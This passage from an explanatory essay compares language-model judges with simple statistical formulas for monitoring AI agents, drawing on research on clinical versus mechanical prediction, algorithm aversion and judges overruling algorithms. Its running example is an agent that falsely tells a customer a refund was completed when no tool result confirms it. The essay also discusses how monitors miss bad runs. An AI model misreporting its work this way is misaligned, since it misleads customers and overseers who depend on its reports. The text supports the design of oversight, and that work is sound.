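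The weights can also vary from case to case. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a text, based on features such as its length and number of difficult words. They then averaged the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. They report that this average correlated better with human ratings than any single judge or fixed panel did. However, they tested the method on new texts from the same datasets they had used for training, so the trees may have learned which judge suits which dataset, which might not help with texts from other sources.

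### Four questions about the refund

The airline refund can show how the arrangement would work in oversight. Suppose a judge reads the transcript and answers four questions, and a logistic regression fitted to past cases supplies the weights. All the answers and weights here are invented:

| Question for the judge | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the last message claim a completed change? | Yes | +1.2 | +1.2 |
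| Does it claim a change that no tool result confirms? | Yes | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Did a tool return an error that the agent never mentioned? | No | +1.5 | 0 |
| Would the customer have to wait to see the change? | Yes | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Starting value | | | −3.0 |
| **Sum** | | | **+2.0** |

The sum converts to a score of 0.88. For an agent that correctly refuses a refund because company rules forbid it, only the last question might get a yes, since a refund would take days to arrive. The sum would then be −2.2 and the score 0.10.

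If the judge overlooks the missing confirmation and answers no to the second question, the refund's score falls to 0.27. That is a serious error, but a reviewer can see which answer caused it and check that answer against the tool results. The judge can give a probability instead of a plain yes. If it is 70% sure that no result confirms the refund, the second question adds 2.1 instead of 3.0, and the score is 0.75.

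The wording of the second question matters because a missing confirmation is suspicious only if the agent claimed a change. Asking just "Is there a confirmation?" would make correct refusals look bad. A program can find most tool errors more cheaply and reliably than a judge can, so the judge should handle only the questions that require reading.

Dawes's rule is 15 to 20 cases per cue, so fitting four weights takes 60 to 80 labelled transcripts, including a fair number of bad runs. Until a team has that many, it can count the yes answers. The false refund gets three and the correct refusal gets one, which ranks them correctly.

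The operator must also decide whether to ask the four questions in one call or separately. Kahneman kept the traits separate to stop one impression from spreading to the others, and Hashemi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question on its own. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both methods with their judges and found that asking everything at once cut the cost of Google's model by almost half and changed none of their main conclusions. A single call is therefore probably good enough for a short list.

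Finally, the operator can test whether the judge's overall verdict improves the formula's predictions. The operator asks for the verdict after the four answers, fits the formula with and without it as a fifth input, and compares the two versions on new transcripts. In Kahneman's army study, the interviewers' closing score did well enough on a similar test that he kept it. A judge's verdict might also help if it captures information that the questions miss. If it doesn't improve the predictions, the operator can drop it and keep the four answers.

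## Why do practitioners resist formulas, and does that apply to AI oversight?

More than fifty years after Meehl's book, most clinical psychologists still combined the facts about a patient in their heads. For *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods*, Vrieze and Grove (2009) contacted 491 members of the American Psychological Association's clinical division, and 183 replied. Of these, 98% made predictions by judgment and 31% used a mechanical method, so at least 29% used both. Those who avoided mechanical methods most often said the approach is conceptually misguided, an objection that improving a particular formula would not answer.

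Employers also resist formulas. *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (Highhouse, 2008) describes a 1996 survey in which 201 human resources executives rated the ordinary unstructured interview above every kind of written test. Research on sales jobs shows the opposite order. Not knowing that tests work explains only part of this preference. In a later survey of 206 human resources professionals, those who thought tests were an effective way to evaluate candidates outnumbered those who disagreed by more than three to one, but by a similar margin the same group thought they could learn more from an informal chat.

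Highhouse traces this resistance to two beliefs. One is that a good enough assessor could predict success almost perfectly, so every bad hire must be someone's mistake. The other is that experience makes people good at such predictions. Managers rarely get the feedback that would correct either belief. *Why don't they learn*, a reply to Highhouse, points out that managers often hear nothing more about the candidates they reject and probably assume they were right.

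Business forecasters show the same reluctance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms. Many didn't use formulas to forecast, and those that did made fewer errors. Most of these surveys are old, and attitudes may have changed. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many became more favourable to it, but many others didn't change their preference.

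### Objections to formulas

Grove and Meehl answered 17 common objections to formulas. They considered most of the objections confused or uninformed, but several are worth taking seriously.

One objection is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician deals with a unique person. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a doctor who recommends an operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die from it, and the doctor replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. No sensible patient would accept this answer. Grove and Meehl's argument succeeds because going by the group's rate gives each member the best available chance.

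It is harder to decide which group's rate to use. Meehl was then 75, and the chance of dying within a year differed between men of his age, those with a damaged heart valve, and those with a damaged valve who also walked five miles a day. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, most of them too small to give a reliable rate. A weighted sum avoids this by assuming that each fact adds roughly the same amount in every group. An agent's transcript raises the same problem because it belongs to several groups, such as all runs, refund requests, and refund requests with no record-changing call. Experts also have to choose a group, so the problem gives them no advantage over a formula.

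Some practitioners say there is nothing to argue about because they use both methods. Grove and Meehl answer that when a committee and an equation disagree, someone has to decide which to follow, since a dental school can't both admit and reject the same applicant. This is right about final decisions, but the expert's opinion can still be one of the formula's inputs, which Grove and Meehl explicitly allow. An operator can likewise use a judge's answers as inputs to a formula.

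Others object that the important evidence is qualitative, such as nurses' notes. Grove and Meehl reply that anything written down can be coded, for instance by counting the words in a patient's file that suggest aggression. They admit that coding loses some of a narrative's flavor, but see no evidence in the research that what is lost helps people predict. Their answer was fair for the clinics they studied, but it holds only sometimes for AI agents, because word counts that work well on one benchmark can fail on another.

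The most practical objection is that no formula exists for the job. Grove and Meehl accept that nobody can use a formula they don't have, but they argue that a clinic could build one cheaply by recording how its predictions turn out over a few hundred cases, or by pooling its experts' opinions into a fixed rule. This works where outcomes become known during normal work. It is less convincing in AI oversight, where a false claim of success may stay hidden until somebody checks the database.

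Practitioners also object that the world changes and a formula soon becomes outdated. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's experience becomes outdated too, and they advise rechecking a formula after several years. They knew of no general evidence on how quickly a formula's weights become outdated. Several years is much too long to wait with AI agents, but the double standard Grove and Meehl criticize applies here too, because a new version of a language model judge can also change its verdicts.

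Finally, a clinician may accept the research but say it doesn't apply to them. Grove and Meehl call this professional narcissism, since few clinicians have kept a record that could show they are exceptional. A team with the latest language model judge has a better reason to say this, because models improve quickly and most published comparisons used older ones. But that only justifies testing the new judge on the team's own transcripts, where either the judge or a simple statistical monitor could do better.

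Formulas are less consistently cheaper than clinical judgment than Grove and Meehl's general position suggests. Meehl once estimated that a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But in 1996, a commercial computer report on a patient's MMPI profile cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes to read a profile, at a cost of $5 to $20.

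Grove and Meehl also suggested less flattering reasons, including fear of unemployment, wounded pride and a dislike of computers that outdo people. They thought poor scientific education was probably the biggest cause. Vrieze and Grove found some support for this, since how much a psychologist's graduate school had discussed mechanical prediction accounted for nearly all the other relationships in their data. But nothing they measured reliably predicted who used formulas once they allowed for chance, so the cause remains uncertain.

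### Losing faith after seeing errors

Until the 2010s, most explanations of this resistance relied on anecdotes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one of these explanations in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants acted as admissions officers and used real applications to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

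In the main design, participants first saw how the model had done on 15 forecasts, how they had done themselves, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay in a second round, where each of ten forecasts earned $1 if it was within five percentiles of the truth. The model was the better choice because its forecasts correlated .53 with the outcomes, compared with .16 for people's own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

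The effect came from a loss of confidence in the model. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

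Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model. They had heard that it was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, then found that it was off by about 23 percentiles on average. But their own forecasts were off by about 27, so abandoning the model for them was a mistake. The difference was more obvious in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the larger of the two experiments with this task, even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its results. In the smaller one, that difference could have been due to chance.

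The same researchers later found that people are much more willing to use a model when they have a little control over its forecasts. The table shows how many people chose the model's forecasts over their own, depending on whether they could change the model's forecasts.

| Task | Participants | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
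| Students' test scores | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 points) | 73% |
| States' airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Students' test scores, repeated | 816 | 47% | 71% (10 points), 71% (5) or 68% (2) | not tested |

The last row is the most surprising. The model's average error was 17.5 points, so being allowed to adjust a forecast by up to two points could hardly affect anyone's pay. Yet it raised use of the model from 47% to 68%, and the people allowed to make these adjustments moved the forecasts by only 1.33 points on average.

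The type of control affected accuracy. In the airline task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount did no better than people who couldn't change any, partly because their changes were large. In a fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model kept more confidence in it after it made mistakes. Limiting the size of the adjustments also led to better forecasts in the long run than allowing any adjustment. An operator whose reviewers distrust a formula could therefore let them adjust its scores slightly, with little loss of accuracy.

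### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The measure was how far they moved:

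weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 to 153 pounds after receiving advice of 163 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight on advice of 0.5. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as other people's. The results were similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favor human advice.

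The two sets of findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who hadn't seen the model err either preferred it or were about evenly split. People's choices also depend on whether the alternative is someone else's judgment or their own. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment.

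Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their work. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, human or algorithmic, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. If clinicians behave the same way, their resistance to formulas may be part of a general reluctance to take advice.

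Two recent meta-analyses measure whether people prefer AI or humans, though both cover robots and AI products as well as prediction formulas. They report differences in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that people prefer AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (+0.27) when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for individual treatment. If either condition was missing, they preferred the human (−0.50). This fits the clinicians' objection, because someone who thinks each patient needs individual treatment may reject a formula even after accepting that it is accurate.

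Evidence of better performance can change minds even in medicine, where individual treatment seems important. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a study that had reported a general preference for human providers. It found that this preference appeared only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When patients knew the AI did better, they clearly preferred it.

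*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a small average aversion of −0.21 among 76,142 people. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years. General distrust of algorithms is therefore a poor explanation for what an engineering team does in 2026.

### What happens when experts overrule a formula?

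Letting people make small changes does little harm, but many institutions let experts ignore the formula completely. Some courts in the United States, for example, give bail judges an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined decisions in one city from October 2016 onwards. As with parole, nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes.

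90% of the bail judges did worse when they overruled the algorithm than the algorithm would have done, and most of them did no better than choosing at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The average result agrees with the older research, but the results also show that some people have useful information that a formula lacks. A court that banned overrides would lose the good ones, but it would need a long record of each judge's overrides to keep only those.

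Dietvorst and colleagues cite five earlier studies, from 1981 to 1999, as evidence that people's adjustments often make a formula's forecasts worse. In Dawes's study of an admissions committee, any insight into special cases would have been in the part of the committee's judgments that a weighted sum couldn't reproduce. Highhouse notes that this part correlated only .01 with students' later success.

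People may also follow or ignore a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial barely changed.

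Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the advice changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, presumably because a judge who follows it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The same could happen to someone reviewing AI transcripts. Clearing a run the monitor flagged risks the reviewer's reputation, so a low override rate wouldn't prove that the reviewer finds the alerts convincing.

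An operator can study overrides of a formula more easily than a court can. The operator can check what an agent did whether or not the reviewer cleared the run, so it can take a random sample of cases where the reviewer and the formula disagreed and count how often the reviewer was right. The same check works when a language model judge overrules the formula.

### Why do teams choose language model judges?

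A language model judge is an algorithm too, so distrust of algorithms can't explain why a team would prefer it to a formula. Threatened professional pride doesn't explain it either, because neither option replaces the team's own expertise the way a formula replaces a clinician's.

Some of the psychology could still apply. A language model judge comments on the details of each transcript, so it may seem to offer the individual attention that people miss in a formula. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that this would make a judge more attractive, but they didn't compare a judge with a formula.

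There is little direct evidence on why teams choose judges over statistical monitors. A good survey would ask teams whether they considered a statistical monitor and why they rejected it. The available studies mostly discuss judges as a substitute for human raters. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of teams developing language model systems, describes judges as a scalable complement to costly human review. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds that researchers justify judges mainly by their correlation with human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calls current practice ad hoc for much the same reason.

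A language model judge clearly costs much less than paying people to read every transcript. A team that compares only these two options overlooks formulas rather than resisting them. This may be the most common reason teams don't use formulas, though that is a guess until someone asks them. Such teams would resemble the clinicians whose training hardly mentioned mechanical prediction.

Some evidence suggests that people lose faith in language model judges much as they do in formulas. *Evalet* (2025) found that practitioners who couldn't tell when to trust a language model's evaluations often dismissed them and went back to reading outputs by hand. To address this, *Evalet* splits each output into fragments and evaluates them separately, so that users can check the evaluations one at a time. Participants then relied on the evaluations more selectively. However, the model found only about 90%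 of the relevant fragments, and users can't notice a missing fragment without reading the output themselves.

The lack of labels is a good reason to start with a judge. A team can write the judge's instructions on the day it launches an agent, before anyone has checked an outcome. If bad runs are rare, finding enough of them to fit a formula can take a long time. Most of the 134 healthcare studies covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) relied mainly on prompting, which suggests that easy set-up matters in practice.

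This reason weakens over time. A team needs labels to know how many bad runs its judge misses and how many good ones it flags. Once it has enough labels to measure these rates well, it has much of the data it needs to fit a small formula. The team can also start with equal weights, which need no labels.

Speed is also a good reason to use a language model judge when the rules change often, because a team can rewrite the judge's policy without collecting new labels. But rewriting the policy can shift the judge's error rates without anyone noticing, so part of the time saved comes from skipping tests the team should have run.

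Written explanations are useful because reviewers can check them against the transcript, while a bare word-count score gives them no such place to start.

But an explanation is poor evidence that the verdict is accurate. Highhouse notes that people give too much weight to unusual details about a candidate because those details make a compelling story, and that experts become more confident when they receive irrelevant information. A judge's comments could have the same effect. The Mistral judge that gave nearly every research proposal the same score still wrote specific comments on each one, so anyone who read only the comments would have missed the problem.

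The fear that rules are brittle is well supported, since trained detectors dropped to chance when Abbasi and colleagues tested them on another benchmark. This is a good reason to resist formulas if a team's agents often get new tools. It is a weaker reason where the work is stable, and it doesn't justify skipping the same test for the language model judge.

Practitioners can also reject a formula because its errors are easier to see. Highhouse argues that formulas make error visible while intuition leaves it ambiguous, and that people are more optimistic about an unknown chance of success than about a known low one. In AI oversight, fitting a formula requires labelled cases, so the team usually learns straight away how often the formula is wrong. A language model judge can run for months without anyone measuring its error rates. A team may then choose a judge that misses 50% of bad runs over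 a formula that misses 30%, because nobody has counted the judge's misses.
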